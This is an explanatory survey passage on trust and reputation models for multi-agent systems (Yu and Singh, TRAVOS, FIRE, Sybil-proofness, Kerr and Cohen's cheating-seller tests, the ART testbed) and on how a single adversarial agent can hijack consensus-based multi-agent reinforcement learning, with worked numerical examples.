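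A buyer's agent has at most four neighbours, and it asks them about a seller it has never dealt with. A neighbour that has dealt with the seller reports its experience. Otherwise, the neighbour can refer the buyer's agent to another agent, which may refer it again, for up to six steps. Witnesses report only first-hand experience, as Jøsang recommends.

Each report divides a total of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", which correspond to Jøsang and Ismail's belief, disbelief and uncertainty. To combine two reports, the buyer multiplies every part of one by every part of the other. A "trustworthy" part multiplied by an "undecided" part counts as trustworthy. The buyer discards any product of "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" as a contradiction, then scales up the rest to add to 1. This is Dempster's rule, from Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes having no evidence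 from having evidence on both sides.

For example, suppose one witness assigns 0.8 to trustworthy and a second assigns 0.9, and both leave the rest undecided. Together they give 0.98 for trustworthy. If the second witness instead assigns 0.9 to untrustworthy, 0.72 of the total is contradictory. Rescaling the remaining 0.28 to total 1 gives 0.29 for trustworthy, 0.64 for untrustworthy and 0.07 undecided, so the result favours the more confident witness whether or not it is telling the truth.

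The system worked well when witnesses were honest. After 10,000 queries, about 46 of the other 99 agents had a reliable seller as a neighbour, while only one had kept a seller that cooperated a quarter of the time. But Yu and Singh acknowledged that the method needed enough honest raters to outweigh the malicious ones.

In 2003, Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, named this as the flaw: their buyers had combined all the ratings they could find without considering who had supplied them. They adapted the weighted majority algorithm, a general method for learning which of several advisers to follow. A buyer gives every witness a weight of 1 to begin with. It uses this weight to discount the witness's reports in the same way as Jøsang and Ismail's system. After dealing with the seller, it updates the weight of every witness it consulted:

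new weight = old weight × (1 − |p − ρ| / 2),

where p is the chance of good service implied by the witness's report and ρ is the buyer's own rating of the service, both between 0 and 1.

If a witness's report implies 0.1 and the buyer's rating is 0.9, the witness keeps 60% of its weight. If the report implies 0.8, the witness keeps 95%. In the example of the two witnesses that disagree, suppose the second has a weight of 0.2. Its report then counts as 0.18 for untrustworthy and 0.82 undecided, and the combined result becomes 0.77 for trustworthy and 0.04 for untrustworthy.

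Yu and Singh tested three kinds of false rating. For a seller whose true rating is 0.9, a witness that gives complementary ratings reports 0.1. A witness that exaggerates upwards reports 0.91, and one that exaggerates downwards reports 0.8. The simulation had 100 agents, with ten liars of each kind.

At the start, buyers' predictions were off by 0.31 on average. The error fell to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. The average weight of witnesses that gave complementary ratings fell from 1 to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 rounds. Learning which witnesses to believe reduced the error far more than asking more of them. At 5,000 rounds, going from one witness to six reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17.

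The test was fairly gentle, because 70% of the witnesses were honest and 20% exaggerated only slightly. Every liar also lied the same way each time. Yu and Singh expected the method to cope with witnesses that lie only sometimes or only to some agents, since each buyer keeps its own weights, but they did not simulate this. The update never raises a weight, so a witness that stops lying cannot recover its influence.

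### TRAVOS: what happened after similar reports

Yu and Singh's buyer gives each witness a single weight. But a witness may be truthful about most sellers and lie only about its rivals, in which case its praise deserves more belief than its criticism. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) designed a model, TRAVOS, that can make this distinction. It is meant for agents from different firms that team up temporarily to provide a service.

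The following example uses figures from a longer one in Teacy's doctoral thesis, *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (2006). A buyer needs a supplier of web pages. It has had three good dealings with supplier S and no bad ones, so the Beta formula gives S a score of 0.8. Another supplier has a longer, more mixed record and scores 0.61.

The buyer first checks whether it knows enough about S to decide alone. Its confidence is the probability, under the beta distribution, that S's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.2, the range is 0.6 to 1 and the confidence is 87%. The buyer requires 95%, so it consults witnesses. If it had seen 17 good outcomes and five bad ones, its confidence would have been 98% and it would not have consulted them.

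One witness is honest and reports four good dealings with S and one bad one. The other is secretly S's rival and reports 15 good and 46 bad. If the buyer adds these to its own three good dealings, the totals are 22 good and 47 bad, so S's score falls to 0.32 and the buyer chooses the other supplier.

TRAVOS instead has the buyer look up what happened after similar reports in the past. It sorts reports into five ranges by the success rate they imply (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on). The rival's report implies 0.25, so the buyer finds every occasion when the rival gave a report between 0.2 and 0.4 and the buyer then dealt with the supplier concerned. Of these 15 dealings, 11 went well. The buyer forms a new beta distribution from these outcomes, and the rival's accuracy is the share of this distribution that falls between 0.2 and 0.4. The rival's accuracy is close to zero because the suppliers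 it described as poor usually performed well.

| | Rival | Honest witness |
|---|---|---|
| Report on S | 15 good, 46 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |
| Success rate implied | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Outcomes after past reports in the same range | 11 good, 4 bad | 22 good, 10 bad |
| Accuracy | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| Report after adjustment | 0.01 good, 0.01 bad | 2.52 good, 0.76 bad |

The buyer then shrinks each report towards ignorance. A beta distribution based on no evidence has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so the buyer calculates

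adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5),

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + accuracy × (reported deviation − 0.289).

For the honest witness, the mean moves from 0.714 to 0.667 and the standard deviation from 0.160 to 0.188. To turn a mean M and a deviation s back into numbers of dealings, the buyer uses

good = M²(1 − M)/s² − M − 1,

bad = M(1 − M)²/s² − (1 − M) − 1.

This gives the figures in the last row of the table. Adding them to the buyer's own three good dealings gives totals of 5.53 good and 0.77 bad, for a score of 6.53/8.30, or 0.79, so the buyer stays with S.

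Adjusting the deviation protects against a witness that invents a huge amount of experience. Teacy and colleagues give the example of an agent with a score of about 0.66, based on some 800 dealings. If the buyer simply added a report of 200 good and 200 bad outcomes, the score would fall to 0.61, and a report of 5,000 of each would lower it to 0.51. Reports based on many dealings have small deviations, so widening the deviation reduces the influence of large claims much more than that of small ones.

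A witness with no history has an accuracy of 0.2, because each range covers a fifth of the scale. If the rival had been unknown to the buyer, its 61 alleged dealings would have counted as only about 1.2 dealings.

A witness can also have low accuracy without lying. Teacy describes a video service that reaches two customers over different networks, so one sees good service and the other bad. TRAVOS discounts the report whether or not the witness lied. This is sensible for a buyer that wants to predict how the supplier will treat it, but it would be unfair to use the result as evidence of dishonesty. The method also wastes some information. When the rival reported rates between 0.2 and 0.4, the true rate seems to have been nearer 0.7, so the buyer could have reversed such a report instead of ignoring it.

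#### The comparison with the Beta system

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta Reputation System to which Andrew Whitby and others had added a filter for unfair ratings. The filter discards reports that differ too much from the rest, so it relies on most witnesses being accurate. This can fail even when liars are rare overall, because if nobody has yet dealt with a supplier, the only agents who will report on it are those with a reason to lie.

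In each run, a buyer estimated the success rates of 101 suppliers, spread evenly from 0 to 1. It had no direct experience of them and relied on 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reversed the success rate, for example reporting 0.9 as 0.1. Others, called "noisy", added random errors to honest reports.

Whenever there were liars, TRAVOS's average error was equal to or lower than the Beta system's. TRAVOS's error also fell as the buyer gained experience of the witnesses, while the Beta system's stayed the same because that system does not learn from past reports. With ten liars and ten accurate witnesses, both systems did better than a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every supplier. When all 20 witnesses lied, both did worse than guessing, although TRAVOS had the smaller error.

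The Beta system did slightly better when every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings to judge each witness by. Random errors tend to cancel out, so throwing away the most extreme reports works well until the buyer has learned which witnesses to avoid.

In another experiment, buyers had some direct experience of suppliers. When half the witnesses lied and a buyer had 10 past dealings by which to judge each witness, consulting them could temporarily make its estimates worse than relying on its own experience. With 20 past dealings, this effect disappeared. An agent with little evidence of how reliable its witnesses are may therefore do better to ignore them.

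These results show that learning from outcomes beats trusting the majority when liars are numerous, but not that TRAVOS's formulas are the best way to learn. Teacy and colleagues did not test TRAVOS against Yu and Singh's method, which also learns from outcomes, and they said this comparison was still needed. Both TRAVOS and its tests also assume that suppliers never change their behaviour.

### FIRE: more sources, but honest ones

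While Teacy's group worked on false reports, colleagues at the University of Southampton worked on the shortage of reports. A newcomer has no experience of its own and may not know any witnesses. In *FIRE* (2004), Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt introduced a model of the same name that combines four sources of information in the hope that at least one will be available. Their 2006 paper, *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, gives the fullest account of it.

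Interaction trust comes from the agent's own ratings of its past dealings, on a scale from −1 to +1. Ratings lose weight with age, and a designer might make a five-day-old rating count half as much as a new one. Role-based trust comes from rules that the agent's owner writes, such as "expect complete honesty from agents with the same owner". Witness reputation comes from other agents' ratings, which the agent finds through a version of Yu and Singh's referrals.

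The new idea was certified reputation, in which a supplier asks its customer for a signed rating after each dealing and keeps it, much as a job applicant collects references. The supplier can then show these ratings to a stranger immediately, and the digital signature prevents it from altering them. Huynh and colleagues expect the ratings to make the supplier look better than it is, because it will show only the best ones.

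Each source K produces a trust value and a reliability between 0 and 1. The overall value is

T = [sum over K of W(K) × reliability(K) × T(K)] / [sum over K of W(K) × reliability(K)],

where W(K) is a fixed importance set by the owner. In the 2004 experiments, this was 2 for interaction trust, 1 for witness reputation and 0.5 for certified reputation. Role-based trust had an importance of 4, but the experiments did not evaluate it because such rules depend so much on the application.

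In the 2006 version, reliability is the product of two terms. One rises towards 1 as the agent collects more ratings and more recent ones. The other is 1 minus half the average distance between the ratings and their mean, so it falls as the ratings become more spread out.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE with 100 suppliers of varying quality and groups of 500 customers. In 2004, customers using FIRE gained about 40% more than those using SPORAS, an earlier system that stores all ratings centrally. Witness reports helped substantially for about the first 40 dealings, after which customers with only their own experience caught up. Adding references improved the first dealing by 1.5 points, on a scale from −10 to 10, and kept customers ahead for the first 44 dealings. In the 2006 tests, customers using references did better after five dealings than those relying on direct experience did after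 more than 100.

However, every agent in these tests told the truth. Huynh and colleagues state this as "Assumption 2" in the 2006 article and call it unrealistic for an open system. They also list robustness against lying as one of three properties that a trust model for such systems needs. They reasonably wanted to establish first that the four sources were useful at all. But witness reports and references helped most in early dealings, when a customer has the least experience of its own to check them against.

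FIRE's reliability measure depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, so it could even score coordinated lies as more reliable than honest ratings. Suppose half of a supplier's honest ratings are 0.2 and half are 0.8. Their average distance from the mean is 0.3, so the second term of the measure, which reflects agreement, is 0.85. If the supplier's friends sign the same number of equally recent ratings, all +1, that term is 1.

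Huynh dropped the assumption of honesty later in 2006, in his doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. He added a model of each reporter's credibility, which covers both witnesses and the customers that sign references. His experiments included witnesses that lied a quarter of the time, others that lied three quarters of the time, and exaggerated references.

An agent using a model of this kind has to decide how wrong a report can be before it counts as inaccurate. In FIRE's simulated world, service gets worse with distance, so two honest customers may rate the same supplier differently. An agent that tolerates too little error will reject honest witnesses, but tolerating too much lets it be fooled by careful liars. Huynh therefore had agents learn this threshold from experience, along with how much credibility to give reporters they had not yet been able to judge.

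### Reports that an agent never gets to check

With Yu and Singh's method or TRAVOS, a buyer can judge a witness only if it deals with the supplier after hearing the report. This makes false praise much easier to detect than slander. A buyer that believes false praise has a bad experience and then trusts the witness less, but one that believes slander goes elsewhere and never finds out that the supplier was good. In the example from Teacy's thesis, the buyer could tell that the rival was unreliable only because it had dealt 15 times with suppliers that the rival had described as poor.

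A buyer could test the witnesses by making small purchases from a few suppliers they have reported as bad. If most witnesses are honest, most of these suppliers really will be bad, and the buyer will lose money on them to identify a few dishonest witnesses.

Evidence about witnesses also builds up slowly, because each buyer has to collect its own. If a TRAVOS buyer has checked four of a witness's reports in the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and three of the dealings went well, the witness's accuracy is only 0.40, even though three out of four is as close to the reported rate as four dealings can come. The honest witness in the example needed 32 dealings to reach 0.78. Each dealing counts only towards reports in the same range, so the buyer would still not know how far to trust that witness's unfavourable reports.

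Teacy suggests that each organisation could appoint a broker to add up its members' experience. A buyer would then have one source to judge instead of dozens, and could gather evidence about it faster. But the buyer could no longer tell which members of the organisation were reliable. It would also have to avoid consulting both the broker and a member, because that would count the member's experience twice.

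Until an agent has outcomes to compare with a witness's reports, it must choose how much to trust that witness. Sen's agents ignore any witness that hasn't yet helped them, which is safe but leaves newcomers with nobody to ask. Yu and Singh's agents start by fully believing everyone, so a liar does the most harm when it first appears, and could do it again by returning under a new name. TRAVOS's starting accuracy of 0.2 lies between these, but it comes from the number of ranges, not from an estimate of how common liars are. Huynh's learned default is closest to such an estimate, but an agent can learn it only from reporters it has already checked.

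## How agents manipulate reputation scores (from 2001)

A seller can manipulate its own reputation without lying about anyone else, by choosing which deals to honour, when to cheat and what name to trade under. Every scoring system relies on assumptions about how names, ratings and deals are related, and each common manipulation violates one of them.

| Manipulation | Assumption it breaks | Defence | Cost of the defence |
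|---|---|---|---|
| False identities: one agent runs many accounts | Each account belongs to a different agent | Each agent calculates scores from its own trusted links | There is no common score, and an agent without links cannot judge anyone |
| Identity change: a cheat returns under a new name | A bad record stays with the agent that earned it | Newcomers pay dues or a fee, or each owner gets one certified name | Honest newcomers lose out, or someone must check who they are |
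| Collusion: accomplices praise each other | A good rating comes from a satisfied customer | Ratings need proof of a deal, and the system looks for groups that mostly rate each other | Honest regular partners can look like colluders |
| Honesty on cheap deals, cheating on dear ones | Conduct on small deals predicts conduct on large ones | Ratings count in proportion to price | One honest failure on a large deal can outweigh a long good record |
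| Cheating before the first bad rating arrives | The score is up to date | Sellers put up a deposit for each sale | Honest sellers can take fewer orders at once |

Requiring proof of a transaction stops an agent from inventing customers, but it doesn't stop agents from colluding. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes colluders that make real transactions with each other faster than honest agents trade, and so collect genuine ratings faster too. A system can search for groups whose members all deal with each other, but no known method finds them quickly in every large network, so designers rely on approximations. Colluders can also split into two teams, one that behaves well and one that cheats. The first team props up the second team's reputation, and they swap roles once that reputation is too low to be useful.

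*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) uses the term "reputation lag" for the delay before a bad rating arrives. A buyer usually pays before the seller ships, so the buyer may not discover for weeks that nothing is coming. Until then, the seller can cheat others who rely on its old score. In Kerr and Cohen's own system, Basic Trunits, each sale requires the seller to have a number of trust units that depends on the price. The market operator holds these units until the buyer reports back, so the seller cannot use them for two sales at once. The seller earns more units if it was honest and forfeits the held units if it cheated.

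Giving extra weight to recent bad ratings also helps, because it exposes sellers sooner when they turn dishonest. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that this makes it easier for slanderers to drive out an honest agent if the system has no protection against false reports.

### Honest on cheap deals, dishonest on dear ones

Suppose a seller makes nine honest sales at $10 each, then takes $1,000 for an item it never sends, and goes through this cycle ten times. The Beta formula counts 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, which gives a score of 91/102, or 0.89. A buyer with $1,000 to spend would estimate its chance of losing the money at about one in nine, but the seller cheats on every sale at that price.

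If the profit on an honest sale is a quarter of the price, the cheat makes 90 × $2.50 + 10 × $1,000 = $10,225. An honest seller with the same customers would make 90 × $2.50 + 10 × $250 = $2,725.

Jøsang and Ismail's option of giving more weight to expensive deals stops this. If each $10 of the price counts as one outcome, the cheat has 90 good outcomes and 1,000 bad ones, and its score falls to 0.08. But an honest seller that completed 90 small sales and then lost one $1,000 parcel in the post would score 91/192, or 0.47, compared with 0.98 without the weighting.

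### What free names cost honest newcomers

An agent that can freely take a new name can escape any punishment attached to its old one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is still possible when agents can do this.

In the model, a large number of agents play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets any. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, new agents replace a fraction α of the existing ones. Every agent can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it.

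With permanent names, agents can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against any agent that has just broken the rules. If new names are free, the offender returns under a new one, and the others cooperate with it as a newcomer. The agents could instead threaten that a single defection will make everyone defect forever. This works if no agent makes a mistake, but the first mistake ends cooperation permanently.

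A more robust convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent defects with probability q. To see how large q must be, consider an established agent that cheats another and so gains 1 extra point. It has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game next round, when it must play as a newcomer. In that round,

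newcomer's expected payoff = 1 − 2(1 − α)q,

because it meets an established agent with probability 1 − α and ends up 2 points worse off if that agent defects. By contrast,

established agent's expected payoff = 1 + αq,

because it meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra point by defecting. The difference is (2 − α)q, so cheating does not pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the agents are new each round, q must be about 0.585. Each time a newcomer pays dues, it loses 2 points and the established agent gains only 1, so the group loses 1. Averaged over all agents, the loss per round is α(1 − α)q, which equals α/(2 − α) at the smallest q that works. When a tenth of the agents are new, this is about 5% of what agents would earn under full cooperation, and it rises to 14% when a quarter are new.

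Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Established agents must be enough better off than newcomers that they don't want to change their names. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established agents take from newcomers, because they then gain part of what the newcomers lose. Collecting dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would make little difference, because in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

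The average loss is modest, but it falls on agents that have done nothing wrong. When a tenth of agents are new, a newcomer can expect a slight loss in its first round, so an agent that needs the system only once has no reason to join. Friedman and Resnick also describe distrust in an online support group for parents of premature babies, which an impostor had deceived for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

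An entry fee can replace the dues, since a cheat would have to pay it again with every new name. The money is not wasted, because someone receives it. But a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may keep out poorer agents that would have behaved well. *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) suggests giving more trust to sellers that have been active longer, so that a seller loses this advantage if it changes its name. This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

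Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" name. An intermediary checks each person's true identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a particular market or forum. It uses a blind signature, which lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People can still use uncertified names, but others will distrust them, so nearly everyone has a reason to take the certified one. The scheme removes the need to mistreat newcomers, but it depends on an intermediary that reliably checks identities, and a cheat might still get extra names by using other people's identities.

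### Why a score based only on ratings cannot stop false identities

An agent can also keep its good name and open thousands of other accounts to support it. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist this. A function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so two agents that swapped places in the network would also swap scores.

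An attacker can manipulate a symmetric reputation function by copying the pattern of ratings. Suppose B has the highest score in a network of 100 agents, and X has a lower one. X opens 100 accounts, one for each agent, and makes them rate each other exactly as the originals do. The account that imitates B has the same position in the copy as B has in the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. X then controls an account that ties with the highest-scoring agent in the network, although no honest agent has rated it.

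The only exceptions are trivial functions, such as one that gives everyone the same score. Limiting each agent to one extra account does not solve the problem either. Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics* that no symmetric function can guarantee that one extra account will never improve an agent's rank.

A system can tell the original from the copy only if it starts from agents that the attacker cannot choose. EigenTrust uses one set of pre-trusted agents for the whole network. Alternatively, each agent can start from itself and the neighbours it already trusts.

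In one such method, the score that agent i gives to agent j is the largest amount of trust that can flow from i to j when no link can carry more than its rating. Suppose i trusts A up to 5, A trusts X up to 2, and no other honest agent trusts X. X can open a thousand accounts that rate each other at 100, but none of them can score more than 2, because any trust that reaches them from i must pass through the link from A to X.

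X cannot raise its score this way, but it may be able to improve its rank. Suppose i trusts X up to 2 and R up to 1, and X trusts R up to 2. R scores 3 and X scores 2. If X withdraws its rating of R, R's score falls to 1 and X moves ahead. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, that resists this too, because it uses only the best single path to each agent. A path to R through X can never give R a higher score than X, so if R ranks higher, it must have another path that X cannot cut.

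With either method, two agents may give the same seller different scores, and a newcomer with no trusted neighbours cannot score anyone. Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation based on reputation is also harder to sustain when agents hold private opinions. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that a reputation system cannot resist false identities while also being widely applicable and doing without trusted parties. They instead limit what false identities can gain by making trust weaken as it passes from one agent to the next, which also lowers the scores of honest agents many links away.

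### Testing published models against deliberate cheats

Researchers had usually tested their models on sellers that cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen instead wrote sellers that used the manipulations deliberately and ran them against five models in a simulated market.

The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the manipulation being tested. All sellers charged the same price for the same item, and a quarter of that price was profit. A seller who cheated sent nothing and kept the full price, and the buyer found out 14 days later. Kerr and Cohen made every buyer report honestly to all the others, to give the models their best chance.

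The five models were the Beta system, TRAVOS, Basic Trunits, Yu and Singh's model, and Tran and Cohen's model, in which buyers learn only from their own dealings. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100 means that cheats made more profit on average than honest sellers.

| Cheats' method | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
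|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Cheating during the delay | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Changing identity | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Cheap deals, then dear ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Selling through many accounts | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| The first three deliberate methods together | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Sellers that exploited the delay were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The Beta system and TRAVOS coped well because, after the first cycle, their buyers had found good sellers and preferred them to unknown ones.

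Sellers that changed identity never delivered anything, so they could advertise every product in the market, including those they could not supply. This crowded out the honest sellers and made it harder for buyers to find one they could return to. Basic Trunits failed against these sellers because it gave each new account some free trust units.

A seller can win more sales without cheating by using many accounts. If a buyer chooses at random between two unknown sellers, each has a 50% chance of the sale. If one of them sells through nine accounts, its chance rises to 90%. Kerr and Cohen knew of no system that detected this.

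TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system against all the deliberate methods, although it was built to cope with lying witnesses. It discounts reports from witnesses that have not yet proved reliable, which slowed the spread of true warnings in a market where every buyer reported honestly. A TRAVOS buyer also stops asking others once it has enough experience of a seller, so it misses their warnings when that seller starts to cheat. The Beta system in this test gave every report full weight. Its advantage would probably shrink or disappear if buyers lied, but the comparison shows that protection against false reports can leave an agent more exposed to sellers that change their behaviour.

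A cheating seller does not need to know which model the buyers use, because it can try each method from a different account. The only consequence for an account that fails is that it makes no sales.

The exact percentages depend on a harsh market, in which new accounts are free and two thirds of sellers cheat in some way. But Kerr and Cohen did not try to optimise the cheats' settings, so a determined attacker might do better. Their results prove that the weaknesses exist, but a model that withstood one method of cheating may still be unsafe.

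Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a cheat can always find a cycle of good and bad behaviour that exploits FIRE, ReGreT, Yu and Singh's model and a group of probabilistic models indefinitely. No fixed cycle works indefinitely against another model, AER, because an agent needs more good behaviour each time to regain the same level of trust. An honest agent with an unreliable connection could presumably have the same difficulty in recovering.

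### A competition between trust models

Kerr and Cohen had to build their own market because the field's shared test environment, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, could not run several of these manipulations. For example, it used a single fixed price for all transactions of a given kind, so an agent could not be honest on cheap deals and cheat on expensive ones. *A Specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed* describes it as a platform for hosting a competition and for running repeatable experiments.

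The competitors are art appraisers, each better at judging paintings from some eras than others. A client pays $100 for an appraisal, and the most accurate appraisers get more clients in the next round. An appraiser can spend money on its own examination of a painting, buy another appraiser's opinion for $10, or pay $1 for a report on another appraiser's reliability. The appraisers selling these opinions and reports are also rivals, so they have a reason to mislead.

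The 2006 competition had 17 entries, five of which reached the final. The winner, IAM, came from the group behind TRAVOS and FIRE. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, reports that IAM's profit was 28% higher than the runner-up's. IAM estimated how accurate each rival was and how likely it was to be lying. It ignored opinions from any agent it judged more than 60% likely to have cheated, and stopped buying from an agent altogether if that estimate rose above 95%.

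IAM bought no reputation reports. It had only four rivals in each game, so it could learn about them quickly from its own dealings. The rules also did not define what a reputation value meant, so one agent's 0.7 might not mean the same as another's. Three of the other four finalists bought no reports either. The final was therefore a good test of learning from direct experience but a poor test of reputation, which matters most when agents rarely meet twice.

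In *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, Carbo and Molina (2015) tested how much the success of the 2006, 2007 and 2008 competition winners depended on their opponents. They reran each competition as a series of games, each time replacing the agent that came last with a copy of the winner. IAM won the first game of the 2006 series but came last in the second, when there were two copies of it. Another entrant, Joey, eventually took all five places, even though it had spent nothing on other agents' opinions in the original final. The 2007 and 2008 winners also ended up in the minority.

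One likely reason for IAM's fall is that Sabatini, which had supplied more than nine in ten of the opinions IAM received in the original final, was the first agent eliminated. IAM's model is good at finding honest experts, but this helps only when there are some among the other agents.

### Lying to improve one's own standing

The ART competitors lied, if at all, to make money. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), each agent's goal is a reputation for honesty. The agents talk in pairs about how honest a third agent or one of the two speakers is, and each tells the truth with a fixed probability.

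Each agent keeps a beta distribution for every agent's honesty, including its own. The two parameters work roughly like counts of honest and dishonest statements. When an agent lies, it praises agents that have spoken well of it and criticises those that have spoken badly of it. To avoid detection, it tells the listener a slightly altered version of what the listener already believes, much like the careful liar under bounded confidence.

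The listener considers the speaker's reputation and how far the message differs from its own view. It may also see the speaker "blush", which most agents do in 10% of their lies. It then either accepts the message as trustworthy and remembers it, or ignores it as a lie and lowers its opinion of the speaker. Enßlin and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker may be misinformed, but they let the listener ignore this possibility when deciding.

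This simplification can let one lie damage two agents' reputations without harming the liar's own. Suppose a liar convinces B that C is dishonest, and B sincerely repeats this to D. If D knows C well, it will conclude that B is lying and trust B less. If D does not know C, it may believe B and pass the slander on.

The simulated groups developed echo chambers, agents deceived themselves, and group opinions froze. Enßlin and colleagues attribute these effects to the agents' limited memory, which stores only a compressed summary of what they hear. They also warn that their own modelling choices may have caused some of the effects, and the treatment of sincere mistakes could well be one such choice.

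A listener could estimate separately how honest and how well informed a speaker is, but it would need more evidence to tell the two apart. TRAVOS avoids the problem by comparing reports with later outcomes. The agents in the reputation game cannot do this, because they never find out how honest another agent is, except when a blush occasionally reveals a lie.

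## Learning algorithms that average their neighbours' values (from 2018)

Agents that learn as a team may depend on their neighbours for information they cannot observe directly, such as how well the rest of the team is doing. Suppose each traffic light in a city has its own controller. Every controller can see where all the cars are, but receives a reward only for short queues at its own junction. A controller that learns from this reward alone may clear its junction by sending cars into a jam at the next one.

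Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, designed a method that lets such agents learn to maximise the team's average reward without telling each other their own rewards. Each agent estimates the average reward that the team gets in a given situation. It also estimates the value of the situation, which is how much more or less reward the team can expect from then on than if it earned its long-run average in every round. In each round, an agent

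- moves both estimates slightly towards what its own latest reward suggests
- makes its latest action more likely if, by its estimates, the team did better than expected, and less likely if the team did worse
- sends its estimates to its neighbours
- replaces its estimates with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

The last step applies DeGroot's averaging rule to the numbers that make up an agent's estimates. To see why it helps, suppose three agents, all linked to each other, receive rewards of 1, 2 and 6 in every round. They start with an estimate of 0 and move a tenth of the way towards their own reward. Their estimates become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and averaging gives each agent 0.3, which is a tenth of the way to the team's average reward of 3. After the next round they all hold 0.57, and they eventually settle at 3.

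Under certain conditions, the agents' policies converge to one that no small change would improve for the team, apart from errors in the agents' estimates. The links between agents may change over time, but the network must be connected on average, and every agent must follow the same steps.

### One agent that skips the averaging step

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that a single agent can make all the others learn to maximise its reward instead of the team's average reward. It does this by leaving out the averaging step. The agent still learns from its own reward and sends out its estimates, but it ignores the estimates it receives.

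Six fully linked agents that give equal weight to every value, including their own, show how this happens. Five start at 0 and the sixth always sends 1. In each round, the five close a sixth of the gap between their value and 1, so after t rounds they hold

1 − (5/6)^t.

This is about 0.17 after one round, 0.60 after five and 0.84 after ten. Although the five are always in the majority, their values keep moving because the sixth's value stays fixed.

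In the full method, agents also learn from their own rewards, which one might expect to hold them back. Suppose each of the five receives a reward of 0 and moves a fraction α of the way towards it before averaging. They then settle at

(1/6) / [1 − (5/6)(1 − α)],

which is 0.67 when α is 0.1 and 0.95 when α is 0.01. The convergence proof requires α to shrink towards zero, so that random variations in the rewards even out. As α shrinks, the agents' own rewards pull on them less and less, while averaging continues at full strength, so the five end up at 1.

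The proof by Figura and colleagues follows the same logic, for a version of the method in which later rewards count for less. The adversary's estimates settle on values that fit its own reward, because no other agent influences them. The differences between agents' estimates shrink to zero, so everyone's estimates must settle on the adversary's. The agents then choose actions that look good by those estimates. The adversary can also invent the reward it learns from, which lets it choose the goal the team pursues.

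They tested the attack with five agents on a grid of 36 cells. Each agent lost points for its distance from its own target cell and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets. When one agent acted as an adversary by skipping the averaging step, only that agent reached its target. The others had probably learned little about reaching theirs, because the adversary's reward did not depend on whether they did.

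The proof covers only one adversary with a consistent goal, but that is enough to show that the original guarantee fails if even one agent breaks the rules. Removing the adversary after training would not undo the damage, because the other agents would keep the policies they had already learned and would need to train again.

### Discarding the most extreme values

One remedy limits how far any message can move an agent, without trying to work out who is honest. The designer chooses H, the maximum number of faulty agents the method should withstand. Each agent sorts the values it receives, discards up to H of the highest values above its own and up to H of the lowest values below its own, and averages the rest with its own value.

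With H at 1, the five agents in the example each discard the sixth agent's 1 and stay at 0, however often it sends that value. They keep no record of it, so they don't penalise it later. If it sends 0.01 in the next round, they will judge that value only against the others they receive. Trust therefore doesn't depend on a neighbour's past behaviour. Trimming resembles bounded confidence, except that an agent compares each value with what its other neighbours send instead of using a fixed threshold.

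A false value can still have some effect when honest agents disagree. If the five honest agents started at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they would settle at 0.2 without the sixth agent.

| What the sixth agent always sends | Result of plain averaging | Result of trimming with H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | about 0.26 |

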